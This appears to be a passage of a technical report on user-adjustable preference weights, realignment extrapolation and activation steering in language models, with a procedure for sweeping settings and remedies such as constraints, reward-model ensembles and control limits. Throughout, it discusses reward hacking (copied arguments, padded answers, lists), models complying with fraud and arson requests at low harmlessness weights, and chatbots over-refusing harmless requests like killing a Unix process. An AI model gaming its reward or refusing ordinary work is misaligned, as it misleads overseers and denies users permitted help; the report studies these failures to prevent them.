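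The sample texts show clearer failures. When a user asked the chat model Zephyr how to make a fake credit card, the reference model complied and the aligned model warned against it. At k = 10 the reply still gave the warning, but it ran words together and put capitals in odd places. In a third task, PaLM 2 had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. It did this well at k = 2, but at k = 5 it copied the arguments word for word, with a stray number and a scrap of code between them. The number and code are broken text, but the copying is reward hacking, since a copy cannot add a new claim.

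One model kept its win rate at k = 10, while another broke down at k = 5. Extrapolation could not have improved Zephyr much anyway, because its score at k = 1 was already close to its best on MT-Bench, a set of general questions that GPT-4 grades.

### How a rare token takes over

Suppose the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the aligned model gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

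| k | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Writing the rule as p_ref · (p_aligned / p_ref)^k makes the reason easier to see. The third token's ratio is 10, so each extra unit of k multiplies its share by 10 before rescaling. The first token's ratio is 0.86, so its share falls by 14% each time. The third token overtakes the first at a k of about 1.7. A program that always picks the most likely token switches to it abruptly at that point, whereas one that samples already picks the third token about a quarter of the time at k = 1.5.

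If people wanted the third token ten times as often, 0.93 is the correct result of weakening the penalty. But part of the tenfold rise may be an error, and the formula also raises that error to the power k. If perfect training would have given the third token a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.10, the error adds 0.07 at k = 1, but at k = 3 it raises the probability from 0.22 to 0.93.

Much rarer tokens can take over too. A token might have a probability of one in 100 million under the reference model and one in a million under the aligned model. It would almost never appear at k = 1. At k = 4 its share before rescaling is 10⁻⁸ · 100⁴ = 1, about as much as all the ordinary tokens together, and at k = 5 it is 100 times that. As with specialists whose outputs barely overlap, training has hardly corrected such small probabilities, and only one of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary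 needs a badly wrong ratio for this to happen.

Once the program writes a bad token, both models must continue from text that neither would have produced, so their next ratios are probably even less reliable. The joined words and stray code in the samples fit this explanation, although Liu, Guo and colleagues did not trace them to individual tokens.

### A smaller error from working token by token

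The realignment formula is exact for whole responses, but no program can list every possible response. The method therefore applies the formula to each token separately. This approximation gets worse when k is above 1.

Suppose a reply starts with "Yes" or "No", each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. "No" always leads to an ordinary reply. "Yes" leads to an excellent reply 10% of the time and to an ordinary one otherwise. The aligned model multiplies the excellent reply's odds by 10. At k = 3, the exact formula produces the excellent reply 98% of the time. Applying the formula token by token produces it only 87% of the time, mainly because 13% of replies start with "No", compared with 1% under the exact formula. "No" is more common because the first token's probabilities reflect how good "Yes" replies are at k = 1, when almost half of them are ordinary.

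In this example, the approximation makes realignment weaker than retraining but does not make the text degenerate. The weaker realignment matches the widening gap in the second Reddit measure, which Liu, Guo and colleagues also attribute to the approximation.

### Limiting the candidate tokens

Discarding unlikely tokens can help prevent degenerate outputs. A common method, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95%, and drops the rest. How much this helps depends on which distribution is used to set the cutoff. The table shows a 95% cutoff applied to the three-token example at k = 3.

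| Distribution that decides the cut | Tokens kept | Third token's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before combining | First and second | 0 |
| Aligned model, before combining | All three | 0.93 |
| Combined distribution | First and third | 0.96 |

Cutting after the combination makes the problem worse here because it keeps the inflated token and removes an ordinary one. Cutting by the reference model gives the strongest protection, but it also blocks any token that preference training made newly likely. For example, if the third token were the start of a refusal, the realigned model could never refuse.

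Filtering tokens by the aligned model's distribution is a reasonable compromise. It keeps every token that the aligned model might plausibly write and removes the one-in-a-million token before the exponent inflates its probability. It doesn't correct an error in a fairly common token, such as the third one here.

Liu, Guo and colleagues restricted sampling for Zephyr to the 50 most likely tokens and applied a 95% cumulative probability cutoff, but the text at k = 10 still broke down. Their algorithm samples from the combined distribution, so they probably applied these limits after combining the distributions, when the limits offer the least protection.

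### Negative weights on a specialist

The negative preference weights that Shi and colleagues tested involve the same arithmetic. At (5, −4), the product of the helpfulness specialist's and the harmlessness specialist's probabilities is

p₁⁵ · p₂⁻⁴ = p₁ · (p₁ / p₂)⁴.

This is realignment at k = 5 with the harmlessness specialist in place of the reference model. Where the two specialists give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and only p₁ remains. Both specialists came from the same Alpaca model, so their probabilities were probably similar for most grammatical choices, which would help explain why the text stayed readable.

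The published replies all answer one question about arson. As expected, they comply more enthusiastically as the weight on harmlessness falls. At (4, −3), sentences repeatedly begin the same way, and at (5, −4), misspellings and invented words appear. The average helpfulness score also dropped between these two settings, but Shi and colleagues did not measure fluency, so the drop may have a cause other than less fluent text.

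Merging the same specialists' parameters, tested at the same weights, failed at much less extreme values. The merged model gave a readable reply at (2, −1), but at (3, −2) and beyond it repeated one word until the end. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods are identical if the specialists differ only in a final linear layer. The difference must therefore come from changes in earlier layers, which later layers transform in ways that simple arithmetic does not predict.

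They showed the same dependence in another experiment by flipping the signs of two sets of parameters in a specialist's last two layers. The flips cancel out, so the specialist's outputs stay the same. Merging its parameters with another specialist's then worked noticeably worse, but the flips cannot affect the results of combining token probabilities.

Negative weights make errors in the specialists more harmful. Shi and colleagues prove that the combination falls short of the best possible value by at most 2 · exp(C) · δ, where δ is the largest error in any specialist's log-probabilities and C limits how far the specialists are from the reference model. The combined log-probability error is at most δ for weights in the simplex, but it can reach 9δ at (5, −4). At those weights, if each specialist's probabilities are wrong by a factor of at most 1.65, the product can be wrong by a factor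 of 90.

### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by an adjustable strength α, to the activations h at some layer, giving h′ = h + αv. The remaining layers then process h′ as if the network had computed it.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, compared ways of learning the steering vector v. Each vector is meant to make the model include a concept, such as apple trees, in its answers to unrelated questions. They used 72 training examples per concept, each with a question x, an ordinary answer y and an answer y_c that includes the concept.

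The usual training objective simply makes y_c more likely, token by token. Their alternative, RePS, makes y_c more likely than y. It increases

(b / |y_c|) · log p(y_c | x) − (1 / |y|) · log p(y | x),

where p is the steered model's probability and |y| is the number of tokens in y. The multiplier b is at least 1 and grows as the unsteered model finds y_c less likely than y. A second term removes v's direction from the activations and rewards the model for preferring y again.

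The objective affected how the text broke down when steering was too strong. Wu, Yu and colleagues give two replies to a question about which herbs can be dried, both steered towards "positive sentiments" at a strength of 40. With the usual objective, the reply is mostly commas and small words, with "joyful" and "delightful" repeated. The RePS reply has recognisable phrases about joyous gatherings and sunshine, but they never form a proper sentence. The researchers report the same contrast for all concepts.

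Both replies are degenerate, since neither mentions a herb. A language model that graded fluency also gave the two kinds of vector similar scores as the strength increased. RePS therefore changes how the output fails, but there is no good evidence that it prevents failure until a higher strength.

Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that RePS learns a direction for whole sequences, while the usual objective learns one closer to individual words. This is plausible because promoting joyful words is enough to make y_c more likely. But the vectors learned under the two objectives pointed in similar directions and promoted similar words, so the explanation remains unproven.

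What counts as excessive also depends on the model. Gemma-2 models were trained with strengths from 2 to 20 and tested up to 50, while the larger Gemma-3 models were trained with strengths from 20 to 200 and tested up to 400. A strength of 40 is twice the trained maximum for Gemma-2 but near the bottom of the range for the larger Gemma-3 models. Wu, Yu and colleagues chose these ranges so that the added vector would be about as long as the activations. Its length relative to the activations is a better guide to what is excessive than α alone.

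### Why preference rises while usefulness falls

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure the effects of steering with two quantities, preference and utility. They calculate both from the probabilities the model gives to two prepared answers to a question, one that shows the desired trait (A⁺) and one that shows its opposite (A⁻), such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. Preference is the log of p(A⁺)/p(A⁻). Utility, meaning general usefulness, is the log-odds of P = p(A⁺) + p(A⁻), the probability that the model gives either answer.

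| | p(A⁺) | p(A⁻) | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Moderate steering | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Excessive steering | 0.010 | 0.001 | 2.3 | −4.5 |

In this invented example, moderate steering makes the model one-sided. Excessive steering leaves the preference unchanged but makes both reviews unlikely, so the model usually writes something else, possibly nonsense.

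Their explanation assumes that the activations for ordinary text lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface that fills only a small part of the space of possible activations. The later layers have learned to process activations near this surface. Steering moves the activations along a straight line, which eventually leaves the surface, and the later layers then process them less and less reliably. Xu and colleagues describe this loss of reliability by a factor

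D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−q),

where α₀ is the strength at which the line is closest to the surface, and L and q set how quickly reliability falls. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The two quantities then follow

preference = (sα + c) · D(α) + b, and

utility = u · D(α) + b′.

The slope s measures how well v aligns with the preference direction, and the other letters are constants. Only preference has a term that grows with α, because a good steering vector should be nearly perpendicular to the utility direction. Utility can therefore only fall as D falls.

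The table gives a numerical example with s = 0.5, u = 4, L = 100, q = 0.5 and the other constants at zero.

| Strength α | D(α) | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The first 5 units of steering strength raise preference by 2.2 and lower utility by 0.4, while the last 20 raise preference by only 0.4 and lower utility by 0.8. With q at 0.5, preference levels off at 5. With a larger q, preference would peak and then fall, so more steering would eventually produce less of the trait.

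### How well the curves fit

Xu and colleagues varied the steering strength on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The tasks covered psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts like those that RePS used. Preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, then bent and flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides, though in some cases a small push raised it slightly above the unsteered model's.

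The fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings, but the preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, and many smooth curves with a bend would fit about as well. A harder test is to fit the curve on training examples and predict the results on new ones. For steering vectors, the predictions were usually good for utility and moderately good for preference. For scaled changes to the parameters, they were sometimes very poor, and on one set of concepts they were much worse than guessing the average preference. The results support the general shape of the curves more than the geometric explanation for it.

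Utility is also an indirect measure of usefulness, because it depends on the exact wording of the two answers. If a steered model writes a third, equally good review, its utility falls. The problem grows with length, since an answer of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Xu and colleagues allow for averaging the loss over tokens, which reduces the effect of length, but the measure still depends on wording.

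### Training for both quantities

The same paper proposes a training objective called SPLIT, which minimises

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊)).

L₊ and L₋ are the negative log-probabilities of the two answers, and λ₊, λ₋ and γ weight the three terms. The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term raises preference (L₋ − L₊) until it reaches the margin θ. Without such a limit, training could keep raising preference while making everything else worse.

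Graders scored responses on the ten concepts from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. With steering vectors on the Gemma model, SPLIT's combined score was 1.65, compared with 1.56 for RePS. SPLIT scored highest on the concept in all six comparisons, which covered two models and three ways of applying the change, but RePS had the better combined score in two of them. Most of the close results differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 on 80 test responses, which is too little to rank the methods. Xu and colleagues warn that SPLIT does not guarantee good text at extreme strengths.

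### How much of this applies to preference weights?

The steering results apply most directly to merged models. Xu and colleagues write steering and parameter changes in one form,

h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb),

where W and b are a layer's parameters and the multipliers m₁ and m₂ set how much of each change to apply. A steering vector changes only b. Merging a starting model with a specialist changes the parameters in the same way, with the merging coefficient as the multiplier, so a coefficient above 1 is a strength beyond the trained one. The same rise in preference and fall in utility appeared when they scaled parameter changes. However, they changed one matrix in a single layer, while a specialist can differ from its starting model in every layer.

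The comparison is weaker for preference weights themselves, because steering strength is not a trained trade-off. Training at a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness optimizes for responses with the best weighted sum, and the KL penalty discourages broken text throughout. Wu, Yu and colleagues varied the strength during training, which made the results less sensitive to other training settings. But the target answer was the same at every strength, so training did not push the model to include more of the concept at a strength of 20 than at 2.

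A strength of zero also differs from a preference weight of zero, because it leaves the model unchanged, whereas a zero weight on harmlessness puts all the weight on the other objectives. The peak in utility near a strength of zero therefore doesn't imply that balanced preference weights give the best text, or that text must get worse as the weight shifts to a single objective. Someone who wants maximum caution may choose to accept lower helpfulness, but lower utility is not a trade-off that users choose.

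When token probabilities are combined, the log-odds between two tokens change by the same amount for every unit of k, however large k becomes. In the three-token example, the log-odds of the third token over the first rise by 2.5 per unit. Anyone who has both distributions can calculate the k at which two tokens swap ranks, but finding the strength at which steering fails requires experiments on the particular model.

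## How can developers find the usable range and widen it?

The usable range of a control is the set of settings at which the model writes acceptable text and changing the setting still changes the output. No general formula predicts where this range starts and ends. The best extrapolation step differed between pairs of models, and a steering strength that works for one model can ruin another's text. Developers therefore have to measure the range on the model they plan to release.

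### A test procedure

A sweep generates responses to the same prompts at many settings and looks for the point where they go wrong. A practical version has five steps:

1. Choose the settings. Steps of 0.1 are a reasonable start, but the last tenth at each end needs finer ones, such as 0.9, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. If the control accepts values outside the trained range, test some of those too.
2. Generate several responses per prompt, with the decoding settings and length limit that users will get. Include ordinary, harmless requests.
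3. Score every response with held-out reward models, including one for each objective that has no weight.
4. Record length, repetition and the share of outputs that software cannot parse.
5. Read a random sample at each setting, plus the longest, shortest and most repetitive responses.

If two neighbouring settings give very different results, the developer can test the point halfway between them and repeat. Halving a gap of 0.1 four times narrows it to about 0.006. This finds only one boundary, so it cannot replace the initial sweep.

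The sweep needs more responses at each setting to detect rarer faults. If 300 independent responses at one setting include no degenerate output, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. With 30 responses, the same result shows only that the rate is below about 10%.

Developers also need to repeat the sweep during training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* notes that quality typically rises and then falls over a training run, so a setting that worked halfway through may fail at the end. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists early-stopping indicators among the remedies for this problem.

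| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward model | Replies that only the training reward model rates highly | Faults that both reward models overlook |
| Length | Padding, runaway loops, near-empty summaries | Bad replies of normal length |
| Repetition | Loops and repeated phrases | Fluent replies that miss the question |
| Parsing | Broken formats and missing answer tags | Wrong answers in the right format |
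| Reading samples | Most faults that a reader would notice | Rare faults and subtle factual errors |

A held-out reward model is useful only if it differs enough from the one used in training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained five T5 models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models from different pre-training seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different responses more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. Reward models also tended to overrate responses picked by another model with the same pre-training seed.

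A judge trained on the same preference data as the reward model can also miss faults. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained language models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking. A good held-out judge should therefore differ from the reward model in both pre-training and preference data.

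Simple text statistics can reveal faults that every reward model in a set fails to detect. Under a helpfulness reward, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Under a summary-quality reward, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the source. Under a factuality reward, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues identified these patterns by hand and then measured them. Developers can likewise read samples early to decide which patterns to measure.

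A statistic is no longer an independent check once it is part of the training reward. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds rewards from length, repetition and relevance. A developer who did the same would need other measures to evaluate the sweep. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

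### Dividing the effect by the change in perplexity

Some developers want a single number that rewards a strong effect and penalises broken text. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, used one to find safe steering strengths for a chatbot that recommends restaurants, gifts and trips. Its steering vectors cover five preferences, such as budget against luxury. The effect E is the response's similarity to reviews of expensive places minus its similarity to reviews of cheap ones, as measured by a separate language model. The perplexity-normalized effect, which they take from earlier work by von Rütte and colleagues, is

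( E(α) − E(0) ) / ( PPL(α) / PPL(0) ),

where α is the steering strength and PPL is the perplexity. The table gives three invented cases.

| Output | Change in effect | Perplexity ratio | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate steering, fluent text | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| Strong steering, broken text | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Strong steering, one phrase repeated | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The measure ranks the first two cases correctly. The second output expresses the preference more strongly, but its text is much less probable. The measure can fail on the third case because language models assign a high probability to phrases that have already appeared several times, so repetitive text can have a low perplexity. If the perplexity ratio falls below 1, dividing by it raises the score. The measured effect can also mislead, since a loop about luxury hotels may still resemble reviews of luxury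 hotels. Developers using this measure should therefore check for repetition separately.

Calculating perplexity with the unsteered model is safer, because a steered model might assign a fairly high probability to its own broken text.

Bo and colleagues tested steering strengths from −30 to 30 on five open models. The working range was roughly −10 to 10 for a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For two Gemma models and a Mistral model, it was −30 to 30, the full range tested, so these models may tolerate stronger steering. Size did not predict the range, since the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a wider one than the larger Qwen model.

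The tests used 30 user questions and stopped each response at 100 tokens, so they could not detect loops that start later. They also mostly covered one preference at a time. When Bo and colleagues steered two at once, the range of effects shrank slightly at large strengths. A developer who offers several controls should test combinations, because strengths that are safe alone can cause problems together.

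### How the remedies compare

Developers can widen the range by training more near its edges or by using steering objectives, such as SPLIT, that protect general usefulness. Four other remedies change the reward, the training objective or the control.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum weight for every objective | The weights a user can reach | Some loss of range | Indirect |
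| Minimum or target scores | The training objective | Finding the right thresholds | Small or older models |
| Ensemble of reward models | The reward | Training and running several reward models | Good, but only for partial protection |
| Limit on the control | The numbers the program accepts | Testing each model | Working ranges for a few models |

A minimum weight is the simplest of these. With N objectives and a minimum of w_min, a program can convert the user's weight wᵢ into

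w_min + (1 − N·w_min)·wᵢ.

The new weights still sum to 1. With two objectives and a minimum weight of 0.1 for each, a request for (1, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.1). With five objectives, the same minimum limits the largest weight to 0.6, which may be too restrictive.

The right minimum weight depends on the KL penalty and on how much the reward model overrates the exploit. In the earlier padded-answer example, a minimum of 0.1 on concision would still leave 80% of answers padded, while 0.2 would cut that to 7%. The closest real example is the mixture of nine parts entailment and one part ROUGE, but its designers did not compare it with other minimums.

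### Minimum scores and target scores

With a constraint, developers set a required score, and training finds the weight needed to reach it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested this by training GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, compares the reply's wording with that of a human-written reply. The other checks whether the two replies have the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

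They first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. A separate evaluation score, which averaged other measures of text quality and diversity, rose and then fell in both cases. They call the reward at the peak the proxy point, because beyond it the reward is no longer a useful proxy. Their best method then keeps the model as close as possible to the reference model while each reward Rᵢ equals its proxy point θᵢ. Training looks for a balance in

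−KL + Σᵢ λᵢ(Rᵢ − θᵢ),

where the model maximises the expression and the multipliers λᵢ change to minimise it. Each multiplier works like a preference weight that adjusts itself. It rises while the reward is below its target and falls when the reward is above it. It can also become negative, which pushes a reward that has overshot back down.

This method ended with the highest evaluation score. A version that set only minimum scores came close, but its intent reward kept rising past its proxy point. Such overshooting is a particular risk at a corner. A minimum on harmlessness prevents the model from neglecting it completely but doesn't stop the model from exploiting the helpfulness reward, so that reward also needs a target or an upper limit. Setting only upper limits worked less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

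The thresholds have to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the evaluation score level off early, and setting them 10% too high let the model over-optimise the rewards. Finding them took ten training runs, although choosing fixed weights for the ordinary method also took ten runs. A search that adjusted the thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length also worked well. Both approaches require repeated access to a trustworthy evaluation, which may mean paying people to rate responses.

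The proxy points also depended on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues found a threshold for each reward by training on that reward alone, but a different pair worked best when they trained on both. A limit found with all the weight on one reward may therefore be wrong for more balanced weights. The experiment had only two rewards and a fairly small region of feasible thresholds, so the single-run search may have started close to a good pair. The search could be harder with more objectives.

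Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, used a larger model, a Llama with 7 billion parameters, and a different way of enforcing minimums. Their models learn from example responses, and a penalty keeps each average reward above its minimum. With k constraints, the penalty acts like a multiplier of

μ / ( k · max(slack, μ²) ),

where the slack is how far the average reward is above its minimum. The number μ shrinks during training. With two constraints and μ at 0.1, the multiplier is 0.05 when the slack is 1, and 5 when the reward is at or below its minimum. With μ at 0.01, these become 0.005 and 50. The penalty thus starts gently and ends as a nearly hard limit that has little influence on rewards already above the minimum.

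One test used constraints to keep responses within a range of lengths, which a weighted sum of rewards cannot do. If the two rewards are length and negative length, the sum is (w₁ − w₂) times the length, so it can only favour longer text, shorter text or neither. With limits of 75 and 87.5 tokens, the constrained model averaged 82.9. Its loss on the example responses was 0.811, barely above the 0.805 of a model trained without constraints.

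In a second test, Dhillon and colleagues set seven pairs of minimums for helpfulness and harmlessness, from (4, 0) to (0, 4). Their method met the minimums with losses between 0.804 and 0.820. Learned multipliers of the kind Moskovitz and colleagues used gave losses of at least 0.822 and exceeded the minimums by more than necessary. These differences are small. The loss measures how well the model predicts existing responses, so it would not necessarily reveal loops or padding in the model's own text. Dhillon and colleagues also report no scores from held-out reward models for this test, so they may have missed reward hacking.

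A constraint on the average also permits some bad responses. In the padded-answer example, ordinary answers score 0.8 on concision and padded ones 0.2, so a minimum average of 0.7 allows one padded answer in six. At the same β, 0.02, training with full weight on helpfulness would reach that share with a multiplier of about 0.23 on concision. The model could also meet the average while padding every answer to one kind of question and none to the others. Dhillon and colleagues describe alternatives that require a minimum for every response or for a set share of responses, but note that the first is hard to achieve in practice.

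*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies Moskovitz and colleagues' method to a learned reward model and uses the most conservative proxy point from several runs. This should reduce over-optimisation, but it risks the early levelling-off that low thresholds caused in GPT-2. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) formulates a problem that suits a user's slider. The user's weights apply to some objectives, and the others have minimum scores that the user cannot trade away.

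*RVPO* (2026) notes that constraint methods need explicit thresholds and separate cost models. Changing a threshold normally requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute if users can choose the threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining by keeping the model's parameters fixed and applying the trade-off during decoding. The same paper describes HC-RLHF, an earlier method that replaces the average constraint with one that must hold with high confidence.

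### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, so that an error in one model has less influence. Suppose five reward models rate the padded answer 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1 points higher than the ordinary one, for an average error of 0.04. With full weight on helpfulness and β at 0.02, the padded answer's share falls from 99.5% with the first model alone to 7% with the average. If all five models overrate it by 0.2, the share stays at 99.5%.

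Scores from reward models trained on pairs of responses have no natural zero, so one model's scores may be lower overall than another's. This makes a median or minimum across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

One study compared five-member ensembles of reward models that had different pre-training with ensembles whose members shared it. In one test, each ensemble picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared that pick with an ordinary summary. The win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pre-training and 90% for one with different pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the training objective rose. This happened most with single reward models. With differently pre-trained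 ensembles, it happened only when the members were the smallest size.

Ensembles helped least when the reward was factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every member rewards the same easy strategy of writing very little. The doubled summaries and the excess of lists also appeared with ensembles. On outputs far from their training data, all the reward models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is not evidence of quality.

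*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports more optimistic results, but its preference labels came from a gold reward model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles mitigate reward hacking under its assumptions. The proof is compatible with both sets of experiments, since neither it nor the better win rates imply that ensembles eliminate reward hacking.

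The most effective ensembles require the most compute, because each member needs its own pre-training. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that require less, such as several output layers on one shared network, several small adapters, or a single reward model with averaged parameters. It cites a comparison in which adapters resisted reward hacking better than output layers. But members built on one network share its pre-training, and shared pre-training made ensembles less effective in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

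A bounded reward can supplement an ensemble. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) converts the score into the probability that a response beats a reference response, σ(r − r_ref). A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one 6 points above gets 0.998. The extra 4 points add only 0.12, so the model gains little from extreme scores. But if the reward model overrates a padded answer only slightly, most of that error remains.

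### Limits on the control

The easiest remedy is to leave the model unchanged and prevent users from choosing settings that failed the sweep. Bo and colleagues gave users a slider from −100 to 100 and mapped it onto the working range of their Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. If the mapping is linear, a slider value of 100 means a strength of 30. On the Qwen model, the same slider should stop at a strength of 10, though users would still see a scale from −100 to 100.

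The limit has to apply to the quantity that causes the failure. In Bone Soups, even a valid preference weight can require a negative merging coefficient, so restricting the weights to the simplex doesn't prevent extrapolation. With a conditioned model, a program can reject "150% helpful" in a settings field, but the user can still type it in a message.

Limits may also deny users settings they have good reason to want. Dhillon and colleagues give the example of a fiction writer who might prefer a chatbot that is not factual. Invented facts are useful to this writer, so a minimum weight on factuality would get in the way. A limit that excludes only degenerate text does the writer no harm, since nobody wants that text. But a sweep averages over many prompts, so a limit based on it may exclude a setting that fails on maths problems but works well for stories.

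Developers can reduce this drawback by testing each kind of task separately. For objectives such as humour or length, they could let users go past the tested range after a warning. A program could also check each response for loops and regenerate any that contain one, using the nearest setting that passed the sweep. This keeps the extreme setting available for prompts where it works.

It is unclear how much users would miss the settings that a limited range removes. In Bo and colleagues' study, 14 people tried four versions of the chatbot, and six were most willing to use the slider again. Several valued direct control, though one found the slider's numbers hard to interpret. The slider covered only the working range, so the study could not show whether anyone wanted a wider one. Even within that range, participants chose a direction that matched their stated preference only 86% of the time.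 Some extreme requests may therefore be mistakes, and a preview of the result would help users notice them.

Low or negative weights on safety objectives can produce harmful text, which may hurt people who did not choose the setting. Such text can be fluent, varied and correctly formatted, so it would pass every check for degenerate output. Developers therefore need to test these settings separately for safety and should restrict access to them. A minimum safety score that the user's weights cannot override is a better safeguard than a warning.

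Developers also need to test the cautious end of a safety control on harmless prompts. Dhillon and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of chatbots that refused to explain how to "kill" a Unix process, which is an ordinary way to stop a program.
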